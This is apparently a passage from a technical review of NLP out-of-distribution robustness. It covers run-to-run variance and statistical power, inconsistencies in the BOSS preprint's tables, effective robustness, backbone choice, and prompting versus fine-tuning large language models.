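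If scores are roughly normally distributed, two plain fine-tuning runs would differ by an average of about 13.5 points on the first row of the table. A researcher who ran plain fine-tuning and a robustness method once each could therefore find a large gain or loss even if the method had no effect. Averaging over all of HANS reduces this variation, because scores hardly vary on the half where the shortcut works. The standard deviation of the overall score is about 2 points if the categories vary independently and 3.3 if they rise and fall together.

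To see how many runs a fair comparison needs, suppose a method's true gain is Δ points and the scores of both methods have a standard deviation of σ between runs. With n runs of each, the standard error of the difference between their averages is σ√(2/n). A test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time and detects a real gain 80% of the time needs about

n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · σ² / Δ² ≈ 15.7 · σ² / Δ²

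runs of each method. For a one-point gain when σ is 1, that is 16 runs of each. With only one run of each, the better method would come out behind about 24% of the time.

| Spread between runs (σ) | Example | Runs of each method needed to detect a one-point gain | Smallest gain that five runs of each can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 points | Ordinary MultiNLI pairs (estimated from the range) | 1 | 0.4 points |
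| 1 point | Hypothetical test set | 16 | 1.8 points |
| 4 points | HANS, clause or phrase shortcut | About 250 | 7.1 points |
| 12 points | HANS, shared-word shortcut | About 2,260 | 21 points |

The formula treats σ as known, so the smallest numbers in the table are slightly too low. It also leaves out the error from using a small test set, which more training runs do not reduce. AdvCivil has 823 comments, so an accuracy of 57% has a standard error of 1.7 points from the choice of comments alone. Comparing two models on the same comments removes part of that error, because some comments are easy or hard for both.

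Training 2,260 models to settle a one-point difference isn't worthwhile. It is better to stop drawing conclusions about small gains from the noisiest test sets, or to combine many sets. An average over fifteen sets is steadier than any one of them, but the benefit is limited because all three OOD scores for a task come from the same trained model. Suppose each score has a standard deviation of two points between runs, and the three scores for a task rise and fall together. If each method had a single run per task, the difference between two methods' averages over BOSS would then have a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. On that assumption, FreeLB's average gain of 0.9 points is compatible with anything from a loss of 1.6 to a gain of 3.4.

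### Irregularities in the BOSS table

Yuan and colleagues give only one score per method and dataset in the preprint's comparison of methods, without standard deviations or the number of runs. Noise in these scores does not favour either the robustness methods or plain fine-tuning, but it makes a finding of "no consistent gain" much weaker. The preprint also contains several inconsistencies, some of which the published version may have corrected.

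Yuan and colleagues describe the models in the text as T5-base and DeBERTa-base, but the plain fine-tuning scores also appear in their dataset-selection tables, which are captioned T5-large and DeBERTa-large. If every method used the same size, only the description is wrong. If plain fine-tuning used large models and the five robustness methods used base models, the comparison was badly unfair to those methods.

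The ID scores make an unfair comparison between large and base models less likely. On MultiNLI, FreeLB, focal loss and label smoothing scored between 89.2 and 89.8, against 89.4 for plain fine-tuning. On SQuAD they scored between 93.0 and 93.5, against 93.1. A large model would probably score clearly higher than base models on both. There is also a hint that all of these models were large. Plain fine-tuning of T5-large in the SAFT experiments averaged 50.85 on the three OOD question-answering sets, close to the BOSS score of 50.81.

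Yuan and colleagues later compare plain fine-tuning to large language models. They say the fine-tuning scores are the same ones they used when comparing robustness methods. The scores match for four tasks, but differ for toxicity.

| Test set | Plain score beside the five methods | Plain score beside the large language models |
|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments (ID) | 87.15 | 88.63 |
| AdvCivil | 57.47 | 50.67 |
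| Implicit Hate | 63.77 | 62.29 |
| ToxiGen | 68.83 | 65.74 |

The choice between the two columns of baseline scores changes the overall result. With the second column as the baseline, FreeLB's average OOD gain over the fifteen test sets rises from 0.9 to 1.7 points. Label smoothing moves from 0.2 points below the baseline to 0.5 above it, and focal loss from 0.4 below to 0.3 above. If the columns are separate runs of the same model, variation between runs can be as large as 6.8 points on AdvCivil, which is more than FreeLB gained there. If they come from models of different sizes, Yuan and colleagues mixed sizes somewhere in the preprint.

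EDA tied with plain fine-tuning on all four toxicity sets. For these ties to be real, the two models would have to get the same number of the 97,320 Civil Comments test examples right, to within about ten, and also match on the three other sets. It is much more likely that someone copied the row or that the augmentation never ran. Either way, the comparison doesn't show whether EDA helps or hurts on toxicity.

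The bias ensemble's score is given as 17.79 on both ContractNLI and WANLI, but the WANLI figure is an error, probably copied from ContractNLI. ContractNLI has 2,091 test pairs, and 372 correct answers give 17.79%. WANLI has 5,000, so any score on it must be a multiple of 0.02, which 17.79 is not. The 45.5-point loss on WANLI should therefore be disregarded. The error most likely made the bias ensemble look worse than it was. Without WANLI, its average OOD loss falls from 10.5 points to 6.2, which is still by far the worst of the five.

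**Choice of test sets.** Picking OOD sets on which plain fine-tuning did badly favours the robustness methods, if anything, but the effect is probably tiny because the choices were not close enough for an unlucky run to change them. For toxicity, plain fine-tuning scored 68.8 on the easiest set kept and 80.4 on the one rejected as too easy. The corresponding gap was 12 points for inference and 25 for question answering.

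Rerunning the comparison could settle most of these questions. According to the instructions in the BOSS code repository, *ood nlp*, one script reproduces the assessment of the five methods. An October 2024 record in Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists the repository's last update as 8 June 2023. That was one day after Yuan and colleagues posted the first version of the preprint and more than four months before they revised it, so the code may not include later corrections.

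### Separating robustness from general accuracy

A method can raise OOD accuracy simply by producing a better classifier. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* describes a common finding that, across many models, OOD accuracy follows a single straight line when plotted against ID accuracy. A model above the line has effective robustness, which the paper calls exceedingly rare. If β is the line fitted to ordinary models, then

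effective robustness = OOD accuracy − β(ID accuracy)

Effective robustness is the same kind of residual that Boglioni and colleagues calculated at each checkpoint, but here the line comes from a collection of models. Suppose plainly fine-tuned models follow β(x) = x − 30, so that a model with 90% ID accuracy has 60% OOD accuracy. Method A scores 92% ID and 62% OOD. Its OOD accuracy is two points higher than the plainly fine-tuned model's, but the line predicts 62%, so its effective robustness is zero. Method B scores 85% ID and 58% OOD. The line predicts 55%, so its effective robustness is three points, although it is less accurate than the plainly fine-tuned model on both kinds of data.

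Method A is normally the better choice for a developer. Effective robustness measures only whether a method helps with the shift in ways that ordinary improvements would not. It can help someone decide what to combine with a better backbone, but it is a poor way to rank finished models.

The calculation also depends on the line being right. Yuan and colleagues plotted ID against OOD accuracy for plainly fine-tuned models, varying the model's size, the number of training steps, the amount of training data and the number of trainable weights. They found three main patterns:

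- **A straight line.** OOD accuracy rises steadily with ID accuracy. This covers entity recognition, two of the toxicity sets and, more loosely, sentiment, where the smallest models follow a flatter line than the larger ones.
- **Two joined lines.** In question answering, OOD scores rise slowly until a turning point and then much faster. Yuan and colleagues suggest that models learn shortcuts first and more general knowledge of the task later.
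- **A V shape.** In inference, OOD accuracy falls as ID accuracy rises, then recovers. They suggest that models first get better at an easier task, such as detecting word overlap, and later learn to ignore it.

AdvCivil, with its steady downward trend, fits none of these.

A single straight baseline can make a model appear robust when it is not. Suppose four plainly fine-tuned models have ID scores of 60, 70, 80 and 90 and OOD scores of 30, 32, 34 and 49, as in the pattern with two joined lines. The best straight line through these points predicts 45.1 for the last model, which therefore appears to have 3.9 points of effective robustness, while the third model appears to lack 5.2 points. Both had the same plain training, so these differences come only from the shape of the baseline. On AdvCivil, OOD accuracy falls as ID accuracy rises, so a method that merely lowers ID accuracy should be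 expected to gain OOD accuracy.

It would be safer to compare a method with a separate curve for each OOD set, fitted to plainly fine-tuned models whose ID accuracy is close to the method's. The curves in BOSS would need refitting. Yuan and colleagues removed outlying points by hand to make the patterns clearer, so ordinary models can lie further from the curve than their plots show.

### Test sets with little room to improve

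Even a well-run comparison will show no gain if plain fine-tuning already does almost as well as possible. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues collected the pairs of training and test sets used in 177 papers from 2020 to 2022. They kept 101 pairs and fine-tuned 19 models, ranging from 60 million to 13 billion parameters, on the training sets with three seeds each. For 14 of the pairs, at least one model scored above 90% on in-distribution data and lost no more than 3% on the out-of-distribution set.

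A robustness method has little to fix on test sets where plain fine-tuning already scores well. A one-point gain removes a third of the remaining errors if plain fine-tuning scores 97%, but only one in forty if it scores 60%. An average over many easy test sets can therefore make a useful method look weak, particularly with a strong backbone.

Almost all the ID/OOD pairs for claim checking and paraphrase recognition still caused large drops in score, and no reading-comprehension model combined an ID score above 90 with a similar OOD score. The next table gives the best result on some of the harder or specially constructed test sets among models that scored at least 85 on ID data.

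| Test set | What it tests | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD-hard | Reading comprehension | 92.5 |
| HANS, continuous part of the premise | Inference | 70.3 |
| NewsQA | Reading comprehension | 66.6 |
| PAWS, after training on QQP | Paraphrases | 50.9 |
| ANLI, third round | Inference | 49.6 |

This objection is weak for BOSS, because Yuan and colleagues deliberately chose hard test sets and plain fine-tuning averaged only 54. It matters more for easier benchmarks and for the sentiment tests in the RoAST experiments, where plain fine-tuning scored almost 92%.

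However, a model with a high OOD score can still have weaknesses. The same 19 models all scored above 89% on QQP, which tests whether two questions mean the same thing. But on 53 simple checks of skills such as handling negation and synonyms, they exceeded 95% accuracy on fewer than 45% of the checks. Checks like these can still show whether a method helps when the usual OOD sets have become too easy.

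### What a fair test would look like

1. Use the same pretrained model for every method, and publish the exact model name and training logs.
2. Choose the test sets before training any robustness method, using a plain run that does not later serve as the baseline. Include mild and severe shifts, but leave out sets where plain fine-tuning is already close to its ID accuracy.
3. State in advance which test sets each method should help on, and why.
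4. Give every method, including plain fine-tuning, the same number of random settings to try and about the same computing time.
5. Choose settings once on ID validation data and once on a separate shifted dataset, and report both results. Never use the OOD test scores.
6. Run plain fine-tuning at least five times to estimate the spread on each test set, then work out how many runs are needed to detect the smallest gain that would matter.
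7. Report the mean, standard deviation and number of runs for every test set, along with ID accuracy and the average.
8. If the claim is about effective robustness, fit a separate baseline curve for each test set and publish all the points, including the outliers.

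## Do a stronger model and better data matter more than the method?

Instead of applying a robustness method, a team could put the same effort into other changes, such as switching to a better pretrained model or choosing different training examples. *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI* (Stacey, Alazraki et al., 2025) gathers results that allow a rough comparison. In each case, a team trained a model on SNLI with a robustness method and tested it on MultiNLI. Subtracting the reported gain from the reported accuracy gives the model's accuracy without the method.

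| Backbone | Methods tried | Accuracy without the method | Change from the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, a recurrent network with no pretraining | 2 | 45.9 and 53.4 | +1.4 and +0.8 |
| BERT | 4 | 72.1 to 74.4 | −0.8 to +0.9 |
| RoBERTa | 2 | 79.3 and 80.1 | −2.2 and −0.3 |
| DeBERTa | 1 | 84.6 | +1.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3 | 86.9 | +0.8 to +1.2 |

OpenAI's commercial language model GPT-4o-mini scored 12 to 15 points higher than BERT, while none of the twelve methods changed accuracy by more than 2.2 points. The teams' set-ups differ, so small differences between rows mean little. A developer can also use a robustness method with a stronger model, and the last two rows suggest that a good method can still add about a point.

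### From older networks to pretrained ones

The largest step in the table is from the LSTM to BERT. *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020) examines this step by comparing pretrained models with LSTMs, convolutional networks and simple word counts on seven datasets. In one test, the models learned to judge how similar two image captions are and then judged captions from another source. The LSTM's score fell by more than 35%, while RoBERTa's rose slightly. In another, the models learned to classify sentiment from long amateur film reviews. They were about equally accurate on new reviews of the same kind, but their scores differed more on short expert reviews, where the pretrained models did best.

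These shifts are milder than those in BOSS. For example, BERT trained on MultiNLI's telephone conversations scored 81.4% on other telephone conversations, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face speech.

The amount of pretraining text alone does not explain the advantage. The older networks used GloVe word vectors, which were trained on about 840 billion words and word fragments, while BERT was trained on about 3 billion. Larger versions of BERT and ALBERT, a related encoder, lost at least as much accuracy on new text as smaller ones. RoBERTa did better than BERT-large, and Hendrycks and colleagues point to its larger and more diverse pretraining data. But the two models also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not show that diversity was the cause.

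### Why augmentation adds little after pretraining

Pretraining may also provide the benefits that data augmentation used to provide. In *How Effective is Task-Agnostic Data Augmentation for Pretrained Transformers?*, Longpre, Wang and DuBois (2020) tested EDA and back-translation, which paraphrases a sentence by translating it into German and back, on six classification datasets with three pretrained encoders. For each technique, and for training without augmentation, they tried 30 random combinations of settings, trained 20 models with the best combination, and averaged the test scores of the ten models that did best on validation data.

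The table gives the change in ID accuracy in points. The LSTM and convolutional figures are Wei and Zou's original results for EDA, on slightly different datasets.

| Model | 500 training examples | Full training set (at most about 8,700) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | +3.8 | +0.9 |
| Convolutional network | +2.1 | +0.5 |
| BERT-base | +1.1 | +0.6 |
| XLNet-base | +0.6 | 0.0 |
| RoBERTa-base | −0.1 | 0.0 |

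The comparison gave augmentation an advantage, because each figure for a pretrained model uses the better of the two augmentation techniques, which together had twice as many tuning trials as plain fine-tuning. RoBERTa still gained nothing, and the only clear gain among the pretrained models was for BERT on MultiNLI, where augmentation improved accuracy by more than 2%.

Longpre and colleagues suggest that pretraining already exposes a model to the varied wording that augmentation tries to supply. To check this, they examined film reviews that an LSTM classified correctly only with augmentation and RoBERTa classified correctly without it. A hundred of these reviews contained 206 rare words that appeared in no other reviews, compared with an average of 116 for a hundred random reviews.

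They did not measure OOD accuracy, but they expect augmentation to improve it only if the pretraining text covers the new domain poorly and the edits add something the model has not already seen. Random synonyms and word swaps are unlikely to add anything new for film reviews or tweets. EDA slightly lowered average OOD accuracy on the BOSS sentiment task, which fits this explanation.

### How much the choice of backbone changes

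Pretrained models also differ a good deal in OOD performance. Yang and colleagues fully fine-tuned 19 models for GLUE-X, with average OOD scores ranging from 61.2 to 74.6. The table shows nine of these models.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Average ID score | Average OOD score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA-large | 334 | 89.2 | 74.6 |
| T5-large | 738 | 87.7 | 72.8 |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 | 87.8 | 71.6 |
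| T5-base | 223 | 85.9 | 70.1 |
| GPT2-large | 774 | 83.6 | 66.5 |
| BERT-large | 335 | 83.3 | 65.8 |
| ALBERT-base | 12 | 82.6 | 65.3 |
| BERT-base | 109 | 82.1 | 64.1 |
| GPT2 | 124 | 79.3 | 61.2 |

Size alone does not explain the ranking. GPT2-large has the most parameters of the 19 models but came ninth, and ALBERT-base nearly matched a model with almost 30 times as many parameters. ALBERT reuses the same weights in every layer, so its parameter count understates how much computation it does. Within each model family, though, the larger model always had the higher OOD score. ELECTRA's three sizes, for example, scored 65.1, 67.8 and 74.6.

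Pretraining probably explains differences in OOD scores better than architecture, which Yang and colleagues conclude may matter more than size. BERT-large, RoBERTa-large and ELECTRA-large have similar sizes and very similar architectures, and differ mainly in their pretraining. Their OOD scores are up to 8.8 points apart.

Stronger models do better on out-of-distribution (OOD) data mostly because they are more accurate in general. Across the 19 models, average in-distribution (ID) and OOD scores have a correlation of 0.96, and each extra ID point goes with about 1.2 extra OOD points. T5-small is furthest above the fitted line, by 2.6 points. A developer choosing a backbone for text like that in GLUE-X can therefore learn a lot from ID scores, though they overstate how well the model will do on OOD text.

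BOSS allows a more direct comparison between a larger backbone and a robustness method. Yuan and colleagues also fine-tuned T5-3B, which has three billion parameters. On the twelve OOD sets outside entity recognition, it scored an average of 2.8 points higher than their baseline, a smaller T5. FreeLB's average gain on the same sets was 0.9 points. T5-3B gained most on ANLI, where it scored 46.0 against the baseline's 36.2, and it lost 2.7 points on SearchQA. But T5-3B is four to thirteen times the size of the baseline, depending on which T5 that was. A larger model needs more compute every time someone uses it, while FreeLB adds compute only during training.

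### Prompted language models on BOSS

A developer can also skip fine-tuning and prompt a large language model. Yuan and colleagues tested this in 2023 with several models, including OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and Meta's LLaMA-7B. The scores below are for in-context learning, where the prompt includes worked examples from the small models' training sets. Each OOD score is an average over the task's three test sets.

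| Task | ID, small model fine-tuned | ID, davinci prompted | OOD, small model fine-tuned | OOD, davinci prompted | OOD, LLaMA prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 90.9 | 84.6 | 57.5 | 73.7 | 52.3 |
| Toxicity | 88.6 | 78.2 | 59.6 | 68.3 | 47.8 |
| Inference | 89.4 | 71.2 | 45.5 | 53.2 | 30.3 |
| Entity recognition | 79.9 | 48.6 | 54.2 | 48.5 | 0.6 |
| Question answering | 93.1 | 82.3 | 50.8 | 60.6 | 41.8 |

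The fine-tuned models beat davinci on all five ID sets, by an average of 15 points. Davinci won on nine of the fifteen OOD sets, and its average there was about seven points higher. The result holds with either of the two sets of plain toxicity scores in the preprint.

Weaker models gained no such advantage from prompting. LLaMA-7B beat the small fine-tuned models on only three OOD sets and found almost no entities. Worked examples did not help T5-3B, and they hurt its performance on question answering. Davinci's advantage therefore seems to come from being a much stronger model, whose abilities prompting leaves intact.

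Some of davinci's gains may also have little to do with robustness. Its largest gain was on SearchQA, where it scored 69.6 and the fine-tuned model scored 37.5. A model that can already answer SearchQA's quiz questions from memory doesn't have to find the answers in the search results.

Yuan and colleagues warn that the language models may have seen the test data during pretraining, which included huge public collections of text. Nobody outside the companies can say which datasets are OOD for such a model. They consider only a shift in time certain, so they call for tests on data published after a model's training ended. Memorised test data would inflate davinci's OOD scores. But it should also have inflated the ID scores, because SQuAD and MultiNLI are just as public, and davinci was well behind on both. Memorisation is therefore less likely to explain the whole OOD advantage, though it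 could still explain the results on particular datasets.

### Fine-tuning a strong model can make it worse

BOSS compares small fine-tuned models with large prompted ones, so it does not show what fine-tuning does to a strong model. Stacey and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.0-Flash on 10,000 SNLI pairs. They used eleven OOD test sets and called a set hard if the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini scored below 70% on it. The six hard sets are the three rounds of ANLI, WANLI, COPA-NLI (questions about causes and effects), and INLI-I (premises that only imply the hypothesis).

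| Model | SNLI (ID) | Six hard OOD sets | Five easier OOD sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 85.0 | 64.8 | 83.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 92.5 | 59.6 | 79.6 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash, prompted | 82.4 | 76.9 | 79.2 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash, fine-tuned | 92.6 | 65.9 | 81.4 |
| DeBERTa-large, fine-tuned on all of SNLI | 93.1 | 48.4 | 79.5 |

Fine-tuning raised in-distribution accuracy by 7 to 10 points and lowered accuracy on the hard sets by 5 to 11. The fine-tuned model's scores determined which sets count as hard, so the split somewhat exaggerates the loss for GPT-4o-mini. But average accuracy over all eleven sets also fell, by 4.4 points for GPT-4o-mini and 5.0 for Gemini.

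More data of the same kind did not help out of distribution. When Stacey and colleagues increased GPT-4o-mini's training set from 5,000 to 20,000 pairs, its SNLI score rose from 92.2% to 92.8%. Its average on the hard sets barely changed, and its average on the easier ones fell from 81.0% to 79.2%.

The losses vary a lot between test sets. Gemini fell from 85.1% to 58.8% on INLI-I but rose from 83.2% to 88.3% on the main part of MultiNLI. In one INLI-I example, neighbours whisper about a woman who leaves litter on her lawn, and the correct label for "the neighbours dislike this" is entailment. SNLI may teach a stricter standard for entailment, so some of the loss may come from learning different labelling rules.

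The cause of the losses is uncertain for three reasons. First, the prompted models saw three worked examples with written reasoning, but the fine-tuning data did not teach the models to reason in writing before answering, so some of the loss on hard questions may come from answering without reasoning. Second, each prompted score comes from one run and each fine-tuned score from five. Third, under the default settings, Gemini made 13 passes through the training data and GPT-4o-mini made two, so Gemini's larger loss may partly reflect longer training.

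Even after fine-tuning, both language models beat DeBERTa-large on the hard sets by more than 11 points, with less than 2% as much training data. Stacey and colleagues argue that encoders are no longer suitable baselines for robustness research. That is reasonable for difficult inference, but DeBERTa-large matched the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the five easier sets and scored a point higher on WANLI. Some of the test sets may also have been in the language models' earlier training data. An encoder is still a sensible baseline for a developer who needs a cheap classifier and expects only mild shifts.

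### Choosing better training examples

Companies that sell access to closed models do not let customers change the loss or the update rule, which rules out methods such as FreeLB and bias ensembles, but customers can change the training data. Stacey and colleagues kept the training set at 10,000 pairs. They removed up to 1,500 pairs at random, usually the full 1,500, and replaced them with examples they hoped would be more useful. As a control, they used other random SNLI pairs as the replacements.

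They tried four ways to find harder examples in SNLI:

- **Uncertain pairs.** They used the fine-tuned model's probabilities for the three labels to calculate the entropy, −Σ p · ln p, and took the pairs where it was highest. Probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 give an entropy of 1.08, while 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give 0.11.
- **Pairs rated difficult.** GPT-4o-mini, before fine-tuning, scored each pair's difficulty from 1 to 10.
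- **Misclassified pairs.** These were pairs the fine-tuned model got wrong, as in Just Train Twice.
- **Combined hypotheses.** They joined three hypotheses written for the same premise. One contradiction makes the whole a contradiction. Without a contradiction, one neutral hypothesis makes it neutral.

They also had language models write new examples. The simplest set had one-sentence premises, each on one of 51 subjects, such as railways or a medical procedure. Another set used existing machine-written text in the genres of MultiNLI's training data. A third had four-sentence premises, and a fourth also had hypotheses that depend on more than one part of the premise. GPT-4o-mini labelled each new pair eight times, and they kept only the pairs that got the same label every time.

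The table gives GPT-4o-mini's results, averaged over five runs except for the prompted model. Scores in bold are higher than those for both the original training set and the random control.

| Replacement examples | Six hard OOD sets | Five easier OOD sets |
|---|---|---|
| None (original training set) | 59.6 | 79.6 |
| Random SNLI pairs | 59.5 | 79.2 |
| Uncertain pairs | **61.1** | **80.3** |
| Combined hypotheses | **60.8** | 78.9 |
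| Pairs rated difficult | **60.5** | **79.9** |
| Misclassified pairs | 59.4 | 78.6 |
| Generated, one-sentence premise | 58.8 | **83.3** |
| Generated, MultiNLI genres | 58.9 | **83.2** |
| Generated, four-sentence premise | 58.4 | **82.5** |
| Generated, four-sentence premise and complex hypothesis | **60.9** | **82.2** |
| No fine-tuning (prompted model) | 64.8 | 83.0 |

Uncertain pairs gave the best result on the hard sets, but the gain of 1.5 points was not statistically significant with five runs. With 20 runs of each, the gain was 0.9 points and significant. About four fifths of this gain came from COPA-NLI, where accuracy rose from 56.5% to 60.9% (guessing would give 50%). Replacing twice as many examples removed the gain on the hard sets.

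Misclassified pairs failed, probably because many have wrong labels. Stacey and colleagues checked 50 examples from each source and disagreed with the label for 54% of the misclassified pairs, 24% of the uncertain ones and 4% of ordinary SNLI pairs.

The generated examples produced larger gains, of 2.6 to 3.7 points on the easier sets, but these mostly recovered accuracy lost in fine-tuning. On SciTail, for example, GPT-4o-mini scored 84.6% when prompted, 72.6% after ordinary fine-tuning and 81.7% after fine-tuning that included the one-sentence examples. No strategy raised scores on the hard sets back to the prompted model's level.

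Complex examples worked best when their labels were reliable. Without the check that all eight labels agree, the average on the hard sets fell from 60.9 to 58.6. The approach raised Gemini's average on those sets by 2.8 points but lowered the average of Cohere's Command R by 1.2. All three models improved on the easier sets. Matching the examples' subject matter to the test made little difference, since examples in MultiNLI's own genres helped no more on MultiNLI than examples on other subjects.

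Changing the whole training set had larger effects on individual tests. When Stacey and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini on MultiNLI instead of SNLI, its score rose 13 points on SciTail and fell 14 points on INLI-I. Its average score on the nine OOD sets common to both experiments was almost the same with either training set, at 65.0 and 64.6. When they trained on MultiNLI, which already covers several genres, the generated examples no longer improved results much on the easier sets.

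Better data can therefore matter more than the training method, but mainly when it adds something the existing data lacks. This may be why Gokhale and colleagues gained much more from adding five datasets in question answering than from adding data in natural language inference.

### Conflicting results on fine-tuning and prompting

Not all research finds that fine-tuning harms generalisation. In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) compared the two methods using the same number of examples and models from 125 million to 30 billion parameters. Both methods generalised similarly out of domain, but results varied widely with model size and the number of examples. Stacey and colleagues say this work used just 16 examples and found fine-tuning better for larger models, a stronger conclusion than the one in Mosbach and colleagues' abstract.

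By contrast, Stacey and colleagues report that Lampinen and colleagues (2025) found fine-tuning less robust than in-context learning on reversals and other rule-based generalisations. In a reversal, a model learns that A is B and must infer that B is A. This tests how a model uses new facts, so it provides little evidence about whether a sentiment classifier will work well on tweets.

The amount of training is a plausible reason for the different results. A model has far more chance to learn SNLI's shortcuts or labelling habits from 10,000 examples than from sixteen. The effect of fine-tuning also depends on how well the model does the task when only prompted. Fine-tuning can improve OOD accuracy if the prompted model does poorly, as T5-3B did on most of BOSS, but it can do more damage if the model already does well.

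A mathematics test by Stacey and colleagues is consistent with this. Fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini on 10,000 problems caused no general loss in OOD accuracy, which rose from 15.9% to 19.1% on average across seven sets. Nearly all of the gain came from one set, MinervaMath, where accuracy rose from 14.7% to 36.4%. The average on the other six was about 16% both before and after.

*On Distributional Robustness of In-Context Learning for Text Classification* reports that in-context learning loses significant accuracy when the examples in the prompt and the test text differ in domain or dialect, or when the test text is adversarial. Accuracy also fell as the number of examples grew. On BOSS, by contrast, adding examples from the training source raised davinci's OOD average from 56.0 to 60.9. A developer should therefore also test a prompt with no examples.

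### When the baseline is no fine-tuning

Work on BOSS and GLUE-X assumes the model must be trained, because a pretrained encoder can't perform the tasks without labelled data. A strong general model can perform them without fine-tuning, so a robustness method that beats plain fine-tuning may still do worse on OOD text than the original model, as every strategy did on the hard inference sets.

Whether to fine-tune then depends on how much of the expected text resembles the training data. Suppose that share is q, and that fine-tuning gains G points on text like the training data and loses L points on the rest. Fine-tuning gives higher overall accuracy if

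q · G > (1 − q) · L, or q > L / (G + L)

If the remaining text is like the hard sets, G is 7.5 and L is 5.1 for GPT-4o-mini, so fine-tuning is the better choice when more than about 41% of the text resembles SNLI. For Gemini, the threshold is about 52%. If the remaining text is like the easier sets, the threshold for GPT-4o-mini falls to 31%, and fine-tuning is better for Gemini whatever the mix.

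The generated examples with complex hypotheses lower the first two thresholds to 35% and 44%. By this measure, a robustness method can be useful even if it recovers only part of what fine-tuning loses, because it makes fine-tuning worthwhile for more uses. The exact thresholds are already dated, since GPT-4o-mini came out in 2024 and much stronger models have replaced it. They also exclude cost, and a prompted model that writes out its reasoning produces far more text per answer than a fine-tuned model that gives only the label.
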